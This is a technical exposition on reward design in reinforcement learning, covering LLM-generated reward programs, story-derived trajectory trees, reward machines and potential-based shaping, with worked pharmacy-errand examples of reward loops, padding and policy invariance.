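A language model can also write the reward program, including the record of which events have already been rewarded. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* on nine grid-world tasks and four simulated movement tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for most of the work. In the grid world DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and without extra rewards it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The language model's program could keep notes during an episode but lost them at the end, which is enough memory to reward each event only once per episode.

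The model's first reward programs often rewarded repetition anyway. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in about 5 percent of episodes. Another gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key, so holding it for 20 steps earned as much as picking it up. The agent's success rate in a short trial run was 29 percent. The model then removed the continuing reward and added one for progress across the grid, and the success rate rose to 67 percent. After two more revisions and full training, it reached 99 percent. Each revision changed several things at once, so the study doesn't show how much removing the continuing reward contributed.

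The main experiment trained agents with 10 random seeds for 3,000 episodes each and measured success over the last 100. In the version with revisions, the language model could rewrite its program up to three times after receiving the results of a trial run and automatic warnings about likely faults.

| Task | No extra reward | First program | After revisions | Program by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
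| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra rewards helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps, such as finding a key, and the agent rarely reached the goal by chance. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without the extra rewards.

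Much of the gain from revision came from general advice. When the language model was given only the trial results, with no list of common mistakes, success fell to 68.6 percent in DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5 percent in KeyCorridor. With the list but no specific warnings, it was 87.6 and 70.7 percent. The researchers then gave the same advice before the first attempt, including a recommendation to prefer one-time milestones. Across three language models and the two tasks, none of the six differences between first and revised programs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study doesn't separate the effect of the advice about one-time milestones from that of the other advice.

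The agents in these experiments saw only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, not the program's notes. An open door looks different from a locked one, so the grid itself may have shown them enough of what was in the notes. Entering and leaving a pharmacy leaves no such visible sign.

### What a single reward leaves open

Wang and colleagues caution, on theoretical grounds they have not tested, that a one-time milestone reward can still change which path the agent prefers, even though it stops the agent from accumulating reward.

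The record doesn't include the order of events, so an event out of place earns as much as one in its proper place. In the errand, suppose the agent passes the pharmacy just after leaving home, with the door one step off its route. It earns 10 for going in at once and loses 1 for coming out. It then visits the doctor and the bank, and its second entry to the pharmacy earns nothing extra. The early visit raises the discounted return from 19.4 to 20.8 because the reward for entering arrives sooner, so under the best policy the agent now enters the pharmacy before it has a prescription. Without discounting, the extra steps would lower the return from 48 to 46.

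Malegaonkar and colleagues likewise note that their first-visit bonus is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In one experiment, however, it worked better than a bonus available at every step. One network, rewarded directly for progress along the invisible path, succeeded 75 percent of the time. Adding the every-step bonus reduced its success rate to 61 percent, while adding the first-visit bonus instead resulted in a rate of 78 percent.

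An agent may also make a detour just to collect another reward. Suppose the plot graph allows a prescription from either the clinic or the doctor's office, but not both in the same story. The record treats them as two events with separate rewards. If the second prescription takes three steps like every other event, getting both raises the return from 19.4 to 20.4. Rewarding each event only once limits this kind of padding, but a plot graph built from many stories can contain many events.

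The agent also keeps the reward when it undoes an event. It can withdraw money and put it back, losing only the steps it used. The reverse problem arises when the agent loses something by accident, because it earns no reward for getting it back.

Suppose the agent reaches the counter and finds that it has lost its prescription. Returning to the doctor takes three steps and coming back takes three more, and neither trip earns an event reward because both events are already in the record. Going back and finishing honestly is worth 1.0, while stealing the drugs and going home is worth 1.8, so the one-time reward makes theft the better choice after an accidental loss. If the agent could earn the prescription reward again, recovering the prescription would be worth 9.9, but the agent could then collect extra reward by losing prescriptions on purpose.

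Some stories also need the same event twice. A patient may see the doctor for an examination and return a week later for the results. If the record has a single entry for visiting the doctor, the second visit earns no reward. Levina and colleagues discuss a task in which an agent has to reach one place, then another, then the first again. The usual representation gives each of these three stages its own state. A story reward would need separate entries for the first and second visits, but software that groups similar sentences may merge the two visits into one event.

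Allowing two rewards for the same event doesn't solve this. The agent could walk into the doctor's office, step out and walk back in, earning 10, −1 and 10 with no examination in between. Rewarding the second visit only when it belongs in the story requires a record of the events before it, which a trajectory tree can provide.

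## Tracking the agent's place in the plot

Quixote, Harrison and Riedl's system, tracks which events have happened and their order. It arranges the stories in a tree of possible plots, follows the agent's progress down the tree, and rewards the agent only for events that could come next.

### Building the tree and using it

Quixote starts from the cleaned stories, each reduced to a list of plot events, and combines these lists into a *trajectory tree*. The tree begins as a single root node, which represents a story before anything has happened. For each story, the program starts at the root and goes through the events in order. At each event, it moves to the current node's child for that event, adding the child first if it doesn't exist. Stories that begin with the same events share nodes until they first differ, and every path from the root to a leaf is one complete story.

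The errand allows two stories, because the agent can get the prescription and withdraw the money in either order. Both stories start with leaving home, so the root has one child. That node has two children, "get prescription" and "withdraw money", and the stories then follow separate branches until the agent gets home. The tree has 12 nodes, counting the root.

During training, the agent's state is a pair (s, n), where s is the state of the world and n is the current node. Each episode starts with n at the root. After every action, the program does the following:

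1. The event detector determines whether the action carried out a plot event.
2. If that event is a child of n, the agent earns the event reward and n moves to that child.
3. Otherwise the agent earns −1 and n stays where it is.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Because n is part of the state, the agent has separate estimates for the same action at different points in the story. At its own front door, it can therefore tell whether walking in completes the errand or abandons it, which it couldn't tell from its position alone. As Harrison and Riedl point out, each node corresponds to one particular story so far, so the pair includes the history that the position lacks.

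Harrison and Riedl use a tree mainly to keep the agent from repeating the same rewarded actions forever, which they warn may happen if it can't monitor its progress. Storytellers often mention actions that people can repeat, such as entering or leaving a building. With the tree, each rewarded event moves the agent into what Harrison and Riedl call a "different" decision problem, in which the same action no longer earns the same reward.

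### What the tree changes in the errand

Suppose the agent stands at the pharmacy door with its prescription and its money. The current node has one child, "enter pharmacy", so stepping in earns 10. The new node's only child is "buy drugs". Going out and coming back in now gives −1 each way, and a lap is worth −1.9, just as with a one-time reward. No other cycle can earn event rewards, because every event reward moves the agent one level down the tree and nothing moves it back up. On a branch with six events, the agent can collect at most six event rewards, however long the episode lasts.

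Tracking the agent's place in the plot differs from a one-time reward when the agent does things out of order. The table compares returns from the start of the errand, with γ = 0.9.

| Behaviour | Reward every time | One-time reward | Trajectory tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest errand | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Looping at the front door | 36.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Early visit to the pharmacy, then the errand | 23.6 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
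| Theft | 11.7 | 11.7 | 1.7 |

The early visit to the pharmacy no longer earns the reward for entering it, because entering isn't a child of "leave home". The thief earns a reward only for leaving home. Arriving home earns nothing, because "go home" is a child only of "buy drugs".

The same rule deals with the agent that loses its prescription at the counter. Stealing the drugs was the better choice with a one-time reward. With the tree, going back for another prescription is still worth 1.0, but stealing breaks off the story before its last two rewards and is worth −4.7.

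The same event can also earn a reward twice in one story. For example, a patient might visit the doctor, have an examination, go home, and later visit the doctor again for the results. "Visit doctor" labels two nodes on this path. If the agent walks in, steps out and walks back in, it earns 10, −1 and −1, because only the examination can come next in the story. After the examination and the trip home, "visit doctor" is a child of the current node again, so the second visit earns another 10.

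This works only if the tree contains such a path. When software lists the plots that a plot graph allows, it normally uses each event only once, so the second visit is missing unless the software keeps the two visits as separate events or builds the tree directly from the written stories.

### The Pharmacy World study

Harrison and Riedl tested the method in Pharmacy World with a plot graph they drew up themselves. Its 13 events allow 213 stories, which form a tree of 827 nodes. The agent can buy strong drugs, which require money and a prescription, or weak drugs, which require only money. To get a prescription, it needs an examination at the clinic or the doctor's office, and each examination fails 25 percent of the time. The weak drugs let an agent with no prescription finish without stealing.

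The agent trained for 200,000 episodes without discounting. Each event had a reward of 10, weighted by the event's share of the stories. At first the agent chose a random action 80 percent of the time, and this rate gradually fell.

The trained agent's actions depended on the examinations. It always started at the clinic. If the examination there succeeded, it withdrew money at the bank, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the examination failed, the agent still went to the bank next and then tried the doctor's office. If it got a prescription there, it bought the strong drugs. If both examinations failed, which should happen in about one episode in 16, it bought the weak drugs and went home.

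All three behaviours are among the 213 stories, and none repeats an event for extra reward. But Harrison and Riedl didn't train an agent on the same rewards without the tree, so the study doesn't show how much repetition the tree prevented. Their warning about repeatable actions is based on reasoning rather than an experiment, though the reasoning is strong when future rewards aren't discounted.

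In their viewer study, Harrison and Riedl compared the story-trained agent with two others. The baseline agent was rewarded only for coming home with drugs. The other agent copied what most of three human players, all unfamiliar with the research, had done in Pharmacy World. The table splits the 83 viewers' 199 comparisons by how the examinations went.

| Examinations | Story-trained / baseline / tie | Story-trained / human-derived / tie |
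|---|---|---|
| None fails | 23 / 2 / 7 | 3 / 9 / 21 |
| First fails | 28 / 10 / 4 | 3 / 13 / 9 |
| Both fail | 23 / 8 / 3 | 8 / 20 / 5 |

The story-trained agent clearly beat the baseline in every condition. Against the human-derived agent it tied when no examination failed, which is unsurprising because the two agents then behaved identically. (Twelve of the 33 viewers still preferred one of them, so small differences in the other rows mean little.)

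When an examination failed, viewers preferred the human-derived agent to the story-trained one by 33 to 11. The human-derived agent kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while the story-trained agent stopped at the bank on the way. Harrison and Riedl suspect that people find it more natural to finish one thing before starting another. The tree contains stories of both kinds, but the agent gets no extra reward for the more natural kind, so it takes whichever needs fewer steps.

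### How large the tree gets

Tracking the agent's place in the tree multiplies the number of states. If Pharmacy World had 1,000 states, a tree with 827 nodes could turn them into 827,000 state-node pairs. Harrison and Riedl note that the problem grows linearly with the number of nodes, and they accept the longer training because each environment needs it only once.

The number of nodes can grow much faster than the number of events, however. If n events can happen in any order, there are n!/(n − k)! ways to carry out k of them, and the tree needs a node for each:

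1 + n + n(n − 1) + … + n!

The tree has 1,957 nodes for six events and about 9.9 million for ten. A record that ignores order has only 64 possible versions for six events and 1,024 for ten. The tree is larger because it has separate nodes for different orders, even when the order no longer matters. In the errand, the agent has to learn separately how to buy drugs on the branch where the prescription came first and on the branch where the money came first.

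The tree is smaller for real stories because they restrict the order of events and include things the agent can't do. In the robbery study, dropping events without a matching action reduced about 350,000 plots to at most 2,936, and the largest resulting tree had 6,047 nodes.

### Harmless behaviour that nobody described

The agent earns no reward for a sensible action if no story includes it at that point. Suppose the pharmacy has a cash machine just inside the door. A customer with a prescription would go in, withdraw money and buy the drugs. But in every story about the errand, the customer withdraws money before entering the pharmacy. The agent therefore earns −1 for going in and 10 for withdrawing money inside. The next event in the tree is then "enter pharmacy", but the agent is already there.

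It can step out and come back in, which costs 1 and then earns 10, and go on to collect the rewards for buying the drugs and going home. This is worth 16.7. If it buys the drugs straight away, it earns no more event rewards, and the rest of the errand is worth −4.7. The tree, which removes the incentive to walk in and out of the pharmacy forever, here creates an incentive to do it once. (A detector that only checks whether the agent is inside would avoid this particular problem, because it would register the event on the next step.)

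Harrison and Riedl don't expect the agent to reproduce a story exactly. They treat the stories as a space of acceptable behaviour and want the agent to be free to leave it when it can reach a goal more efficiently that way. But an agent that leaves the tree gives up all the rewards below its current node until it returns to the plot, so leaving will rarely be efficient. The agent also gets the same reward for every departure, so using the cash machine inside the pharmacy and stealing both earn −1 per step.

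### Why longer plots can win

The rewards add up along a branch. Without discounting, a complete story has a return of

10 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) − N,

where w₁ to wₖ are the shares of the stories that contain each of its k events and N is the number of steps that earn no event reward. Now suppose the agent can choose a plot with one more event, which appears in a share w of the stories and takes m additional unrewarded steps. The longer plot changes the return by 10w − m. The extra event is therefore worth a detour whenever its weighted reward exceeds the number of steps spent getting to it. An event in half the stories justifies a detour of up to four steps, whether or not it helps with the task.

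Exclusions in the plot graph prevent some of this padding. With a one-time reward, the agent gained by collecting prescriptions from both the clinic and the doctor's office. If no story contains both events, the tree has no path that rewards both. Exclusions don't help with optional events, such as browsing the shelves or chatting to the pharmacist, because stories with and without them are equally acceptable. If the tree includes both versions, the agent gets more reward from the longer one, as long as the detour is short enough.

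Discounting weakens the incentive to take a detour, because the detour delays all later rewards. The condition is the same as for a reward loop, C > (1 − γᵏ)F, where C is now the value of the detour, k is its length and F is the return from skipping it. Unlike a loop, the detour can be taken only once.

Without discounting, an optional event that takes two ordinary steps and happens on the third is worthwhile if it appears in more than 20 percent of the stories. With γ at 0.9, that threshold rises to 89 percent for an agent about to enter the pharmacy, because the event would delay the almost 20 points of return still to come. For an agent with only the trip home left, the threshold is 44 percent. Pharmacy World had no discounting, so the incentive to pad was at its strongest there.

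### Rare events and frequent ones

Harrison and Riedl weight rewards by frequency because they expect the events that matter most to the outcome to appear in the most stories. This seems reasonable for an event everyone needs, like leaving home, but it works less well for events that matter only in unusual circumstances. Imagine that in one story out of fifty, the pharmacist notices that two drugs are dangerous together and the customer goes back to the doctor. Returning to the doctor would earn 0.2, which is less than the penalty for one extra step.

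A low reward does no harm if the event is the only way forward. An agent that has failed both examinations will buy the weak drugs even for a small reward, because the reward for going home comes after that event. A low reward becomes a problem when the agent can take another branch that avoids the event, as most stories do when the event is rare.

This affects ordinary obligations too, since storytellers skip what seems obvious. If only one writer in five mentions paying, the reward for paying is 2, and the tree probably contains a plot without it. If paying also takes three more steps than walking out with the goods, the agent will choose the plot without paying. In the extreme case, buying earned no reward at all in Pharmacy World, and the agent went back to stealing. Harrison and Riedl conclude from this that the reward for buying has to be large enough to offset the extra steps, but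 frequency alone doesn't ensure that.

Splitting an event into alternatives has a similar effect. Getting a prescription may be essential, but if the character gets it from the clinic in half the stories and from the doctor's office in the other half, each version earns a reward of only 5.

The weights can also be too high, depending on which stories the program counts. In Pharmacy World, it counted the 213 plots from the plot graph, and an event that can happen at many points appears in many plots. Suppose a single writer has the customer buy a newspaper, and the software concludes that this is optional and can happen at any time between leaving home and going home. If the errand has two plots without the newspaper, and each has five places where the purchase could happen, there are ten more plots with it. Buying a newspaper then appears in 10 of the 12 plots, or 83 percent, and earns 8.3,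 enough to justify a detour of eight steps. Counting the original stories instead would avoid this, at least if people wrote those stories.

### Reward machines

Researchers who write the rewards themselves have developed a similar device. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. In its simple form, a *reward machine* has five parts, written ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

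- U is a finite set of machine states, each standing for a stage of the task.
- u₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is the set of final states, which end the task.
- δᵤ is a rule that gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just happened.
- δᵣ is a rule that gives the reward from the same information.

As with Quixote, the agent chooses its action based on both the state of the world and the state of the machine. A trajectory tree is a reward machine whose states are the nodes. A reward machine also lets different routes lead to the same state. In one of the tasks, an agent has to bring coffee and mail to an office and can pick them up in either order. A tree needs 7 nodes for this because it keeps the two orders separate all the way to the office. A reward machine needs 5 states because both orders lead to the same state once the agent has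 both items. The errand would need 8 states instead of 12 nodes.

Merging states can't help when the order of events still matters, and when n events can happen in any order, it still leaves 2ⁿ states. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore also use each experience to teach the agent about every stage. Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that going to the office doesn't produce coffee. Their method also computes the reward and next state the machine would have given from every other stage, so the agent also learns how to reach the office once it has coffee. In their experiments, agents that did this always outperformed agents that learned only from the actual stage.

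The same idea should work for a story tree, although a tree with 827 nodes would need 827 updates per step. Another of their methods trains a separate small policy for each move from one machine state to the next. It often learned faster at first but tended to settle on worse behaviour, because each small policy is trained to reach its own event quickly, regardless of what follows. Quixote avoids this by learning a single set of estimates for the whole tree.

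Tracking progress doesn't by itself prevent repetition. In one reward-machine task, a simulated robot runs back and forth between two points and earns a reward of 1,000 for every lap. The machine returns to an earlier state after each lap, so the robot can earn the reward again. This task was meant to encourage repetition, and the best agents completed about nine laps in 1,000 steps. A trajectory tree prevents reward loops because it can't return to an earlier node, but a reward machine prevents them only if its designer ensures that no cycle gives a net positive reward. A reward machine can't count an unlimited number of visits, but it can distinguish a first visit from a second by giving each its own state.

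### Machines written by language models

Until recently, an expert usually had to design a reward machine. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to design one from a short description of the task. One model writes the machine and the code that detects events, and a second reviews the result over several rounds, with instructions to look for unintended loops and rewards that an agent could exploit. A person can also step in, and in one task had to point out that the first version didn't cover an agent that picks up a key and drops it again. The corrected machine gives 0.1 for getting the key and subtracts 0.1 for losing it.

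Creus Castanver and colleagues also state two conditions under which the machine's rewards should leave the best policy for the original task unchanged. No cycle may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must be larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. They write that all their machines meet the condition on cycles, but the one they print for a robot arm doesn't. The arm earns 0.20 for approaching an object and 0.40 for grasping it. Letting go brings a penalty of 0.40 and returns the machine to its starting state, so the arm can repeat the cycle for a net reward of 0.20 each time.

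A person had already adjusted the rewards in this machine because the arm was grasping objects without moving them to the target. In most tasks the arm still succeeded more often than one trained only on the final reward, so the loop evidently didn't dominate its behavior. Neither the reviewing model nor the people involved removed the loop, even though adding up three numbers is enough to find it. A program could run this check automatically for every cycle in a machine.

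The two conditions don't address padding, since they only compare finishing with not finishing. In the KeyCorridor task, an agent that has found the key earns 0.50 for opening a red door, plus 0.25 if it first crosses a purple door with the key. The agent may have to cross the purple door anyway, in which case the extra reward is harmless. But the example shows how padding can be introduced, because the machine got its intermediate rewards after a person found the first version too sparse and suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors.

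*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) avoids both problems by rewarding only completion. A language model turns a one-sentence command into a machine, and a second model, which can interpret images, detects the events. The language model's instructions specify a reward of 0 for every intermediate event, 1 for completing the task, and −1 for undoing a completed task, so an agent gains nothing lasting from repeating or adding events. But when a command asks for repetition, such as visiting three objects over and over, each full cycle earns 1.

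The machines matched an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. This is encouraging, but Parac and Ardon trained their agents on the expert's machines, so the study doesn't show how agents behave with the generated ones. The study's commands are also easier to work from than stories. "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle" gives the order explicitly, while a program working from stories has to infer it from many differing accounts.

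Other recent systems also differ in whether they reward each step or only the completed sequence. The reward machine in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the agent has completed the whole sequence. An expert-designed machine in *RLAF* (2025) gives 5 for each subgoal completed in the correct order and 10 at the end, which is closer to Quixote. A single fixed order leaves the agent little room to pad the sequence with extra rewarded events, but a story tree lets it choose between routes.

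Quixote could also reward only completion, by giving the same amount at every leaf of the tree. The agent would then have no reason to prefer a longer plot, and the penalty for each step would lead it to the shortest one. It would skip the newspaper, but also any courtesy that some of the stories leave out. If one of the plots omits paying, the agent would probably choose it.

Rewarding only completion also leaves the agent without guidance until it has finished an entire story, which is the problem event rewards were supposed to solve. Parac and Ardon restore that guidance with potential-based shaping, which rewards progress through the machine without changing which policies are best.

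## Potential-based shaping: paying for progress and charging for its loss

One-time rewards and trajectory trees stop reward loops by giving nothing for a repeat. Potential-based shaping lets the agent earn the same reward again, but charges it whenever it undoes the progress it was rewarded for. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

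F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a much more promising state earns a reward, and moving to a less promising one brings a penalty. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to the task reward never changes which policies are best. This *policy invariance* rules out padding as well as loops, but it also means that shaping can't turn an agent away from theft if the task reward alone favors theft.

### The pharmacy door again

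Let Φ be 10 inside the pharmacy and 0 outside, with γ at 0.9. Stepping in earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and stepping out earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The exit comes one step later, so its discounted value is −9, and the two rewards cancel. A lap was worth 9.1 with an event reward for every entrance, but with shaping it is worth −1.9, the discounted penalty for two ordinary steps.

When the detector checked only whether the agent was in the pharmacy, standing still there earned more reward than any other loop. Under shaping, each step of waiting there earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The table shows only the shaping rewards for an agent that enters, waits for one step and leaves.

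| Action | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start | Total so far | Discounted potential of the new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Wait | −1 | −0.9 | 8.1 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Leave | −10 | −8.1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match in every row. At any moment, the agent has earned exactly what its current position is worth, however it got there, and it loses all of that when it leaves.

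The same rule handles a lost prescription better than either kind of event reward. A one-time reward gives the agent nothing for replacing it, while a reward for every prescription lets the agent gain by losing them on purpose. If holding a prescription adds 10 to the potential, shaping penalizes the agent 10 for losing it and rewards it 9 for getting another, so the agent has a reason to replace a lost prescription but can't gain by losing one deliberately.

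### Why the rewards cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Multiplying out the second bracket gives γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and its last term cancels the γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket. The third bracket cancels the γ²Φ(s₂) in the same way, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends survive:

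γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point in terms of single steps: the potential the agent gains on one move is subtracted on the next. The derivation doesn't depend on how the environment works, so the result holds whatever the rules for moving between states, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes.

A cycle of n steps starts and ends in the same state s, so its shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), or

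−(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s).

If every potential is zero or greater, this sum is zero or less. Leaving the pharmacy and returning, for example, gives −(1 − 0.81) × 10 = −1.9. Without discounting, every cycle gives zero.

Potentials can be negative, however, and then a cycle can have a positive sum. Suppose Φ is −10 outside the pharmacy and 0 inside. Stepping in earns 10 and stepping out earns −9, so a lap from outside is worth 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The agent still has no reason to keep circling. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a cycle may generate shaping reward, but the agent can't raise its return by looping, because every other policy collects the same total shaping reward.

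This follows from the earlier loop condition, under which looping is worthwhile when C > (1 − γᵏ)F, where C is the value of one lap, k is its length and F here is the return from finishing. In this example, looping forever earns 1.9 / 0.19 = 10 in shaping rewards. Going in and finishing the errand also earns 10 if the final state has zero potential. One lap gains 1.9 but delays the return of 10 by two steps, which loses 0.19 × 10 = 1.9. The gain and loss are equal for any potential and any cycle, so whether another lap is worthwhile depends only on the task reward.

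The factor γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but with discounting, omitting it can make looping worthwhile again. With a plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and the original potentials, the agent gains 10 by stepping in and loses 10 by stepping out one step later, so a lap gains 10 − 9 = 1. This is less than the 1.9 penalty for the two steps. But if the potential inside were 20, the lap would gain 2, giving the agent a small net gain each time.

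When there is no discounting, the plain difference in potential is the correct formula. Klassen applies it to the example in which 3 points for each step towards the goal made a round trip worthwhile. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, the agent still earns an extra 3 points for a step forward, but now loses an extra 3 for a step back. It therefore loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before any reward was added. The circling bicycle's reward had no such penalty for riding away from the goal.

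### Why the best policy stays the same

If an episode never ends, γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

A second proof, which Klassen sets out, works one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything that follows:

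Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, E averages over chance, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, putting the copy with the minus sign inside the maximum. The equation becomes

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

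The first three terms inside the average are the task reward plus the shaping reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q(s, a) − Φ(s) solves it. Since the equation has only one solution, the values in the shaped task are the original values minus Φ(s). For example, if two actions in a state with potential 10 were worth 7 and 5, they are now worth −3 and −5, and the first is still better by 2.

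The same subtraction applies to every policy, so a policy that falls 2 points short of the best one in the original task also falls 2 points short in the shaped task. An agent that learns a nearly optimal policy under shaping has therefore learned a nearly optimal policy for the original task.

It also follows from the proof that if Φ(s) were exactly the best return available from s, the best action in every state would have a value of zero and every worse action would have a negative value. The agent could then recognize a mistake by its immediate consequences, without waiting for the end of the episode. Nobody knows the best returns before training, but Klassen suggests choosing a potential that approximates them.

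### The potential of the final state

Most tasks do end, and then the term γ^TΦ(s_T) doesn't disappear. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it can lead an agent to choose the worse ending. From a state with a potential of zero, an agent can move to either of two final states. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, the agent earns 900 for the first and 109 for the second, so it picks the ending with no task reward. It does the same for any γ above about 0.1.

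The shaping formula is intact here, but the episode ends before the agent has to give the potential back. An earlier repair set the shaping reward for the last move to zero. Grześ points out that this fails because the states just before the endings can differ in potential in the same way. Setting the potential of the final state to zero does work. The shaping reward for the last move then subtracts the agent's remaining potential, so the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) however the episode ends.

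This also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The agent's state at the cutoff is final for that episode, so it needs a potential of zero, even though it keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Otherwise, an agent that knew time was running out could hurry back into the pharmacy just to end in a promising state.

Without discounting, a one-time event reward is potential-based shaping that omits this final deduction. Suppose the potential is 10 for each event in the record. A new event raises it by 10 and a repeated event leaves it unchanged, which matches the one-time reward. In the errand, the first five events earn 50. The sixth, going home, ends the episode, so under strict shaping the potential drops from 50 to 0 and the last step earns −50. An agent that had also collected a second prescription would have earned 60 and then lost 60. The one-time reward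 stops loops because repeats earn nothing, but it still rewards padding because it never deducts the points already earned.

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the undiscounted version for software that decides when a language-model agent should retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit. If the final potential is zero, shaping doesn't change the best policy for running the agent. But a bonus for a particular operation, such as checking, can make unnecessary checks part of the best policy. Yi and Song avoid this problem in their experiments by rewarding only the quality of the final result.

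### Whether other rewards can be safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma explains that this means no other form is safe in every possible environment, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. An event reward may still be safe in a particular environment. For example, if every route through a task triggers an event once, and at the same step, rewarding that event can't affect the choice of route. But a designer who takes rewards from stories usually hasn't checked every route.

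Some researchers have found safe rewards by adding other requirements. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that records an agent's exploration bonuses and subtracts them all before the episode ends. The subtractions may depend on what the agent has already done, but not on what it does later. The group's second method uses the agent's estimates to check whether a bonus would make a worse action look better, and corrects the bonus if it would. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, the second method kept the benefits of the exploration bonus, while the group's earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The second method's guarantee depends on what the agent has learned by the end of training, whereas the guarantee for a potential depends only on its formula.

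### Flags collected in order

Klassen describes a small experiment by Ng, Harada and Russell that is the closest early analogue to a plot. An agent in a grid has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The state includes the number of flags collected, much as Quixote's state includes the current node of its tree.

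The researchers built the potential from an estimate of how much of the journey was left:

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed, and t is a rough estimate of the steps to the goal. The journey has five legs, four to flags and one to the goal, and the formula treats them as equally long. The 0.5 places the agent halfway along its current leg, which is about right on average.

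If t were 20, the potential would start at −18 and rise to −14, −10, −6 and −2 as the agent collected the flags. Each flag would earn 4, and reaching the goal, where the potential is zero, would earn the last 2. Any agent that finishes therefore gets 18 in total, whatever route it takes, and wandering between flags earns nothing extra.

The researchers compared learning curves for this potential, no shaping, and a more carefully tuned estimate, and found that such potentials could shorten learning substantially. In a simpler grid with no flags, they used the negative distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because an attempted step makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average. They also tried half that amount. The guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate, and in the flag world it was crude, since it didn't indicate the direction of the next flag.

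The subgoals were still easier to work with than plot events. The designers knew that all four flags were necessary, knew their order, and could estimate the length of the journey. They also didn't have to account for an agent putting a flag down.

### A potential as a first guess

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards in addition to the task reward. The second receives only the task reward, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that the same experiences change both agents' estimates by the same amounts.

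After each action, Q-learning compares its old estimate with what just happened and moves the estimate part of the way towards the new evidence. The size of the surprise is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The first agent adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this as a reward. The second agent gets the same two terms from its higher estimates. Its estimates for s′ are higher by Φ(s′), which contributes γΦ(s′), and its old estimate for s is higher by Φ(s), which contributes −Φ(s). The surprises are therefore equal on the first step, and both agents' estimates move by the same amount. The gap between the two tables stays Φ(s), so the same argument applies to the next step.

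In the pharmacy door example, the first agent's estimates all start at 0, and the second agent's start at 10 inside and 0 outside. Both agents receive a reward of −1 for stepping inside. The first agent's surprise is −1 + 9 + 0 − 0 = 8, and the second agent's is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8.

If both agents move their estimates halfway, stepping in from outside is worth 4 to each. When they step out again, the first agent's surprise is −1 − 10 + 0.9 × 4 − 0 = −7.4, and the second's is −1 + 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −7.4.

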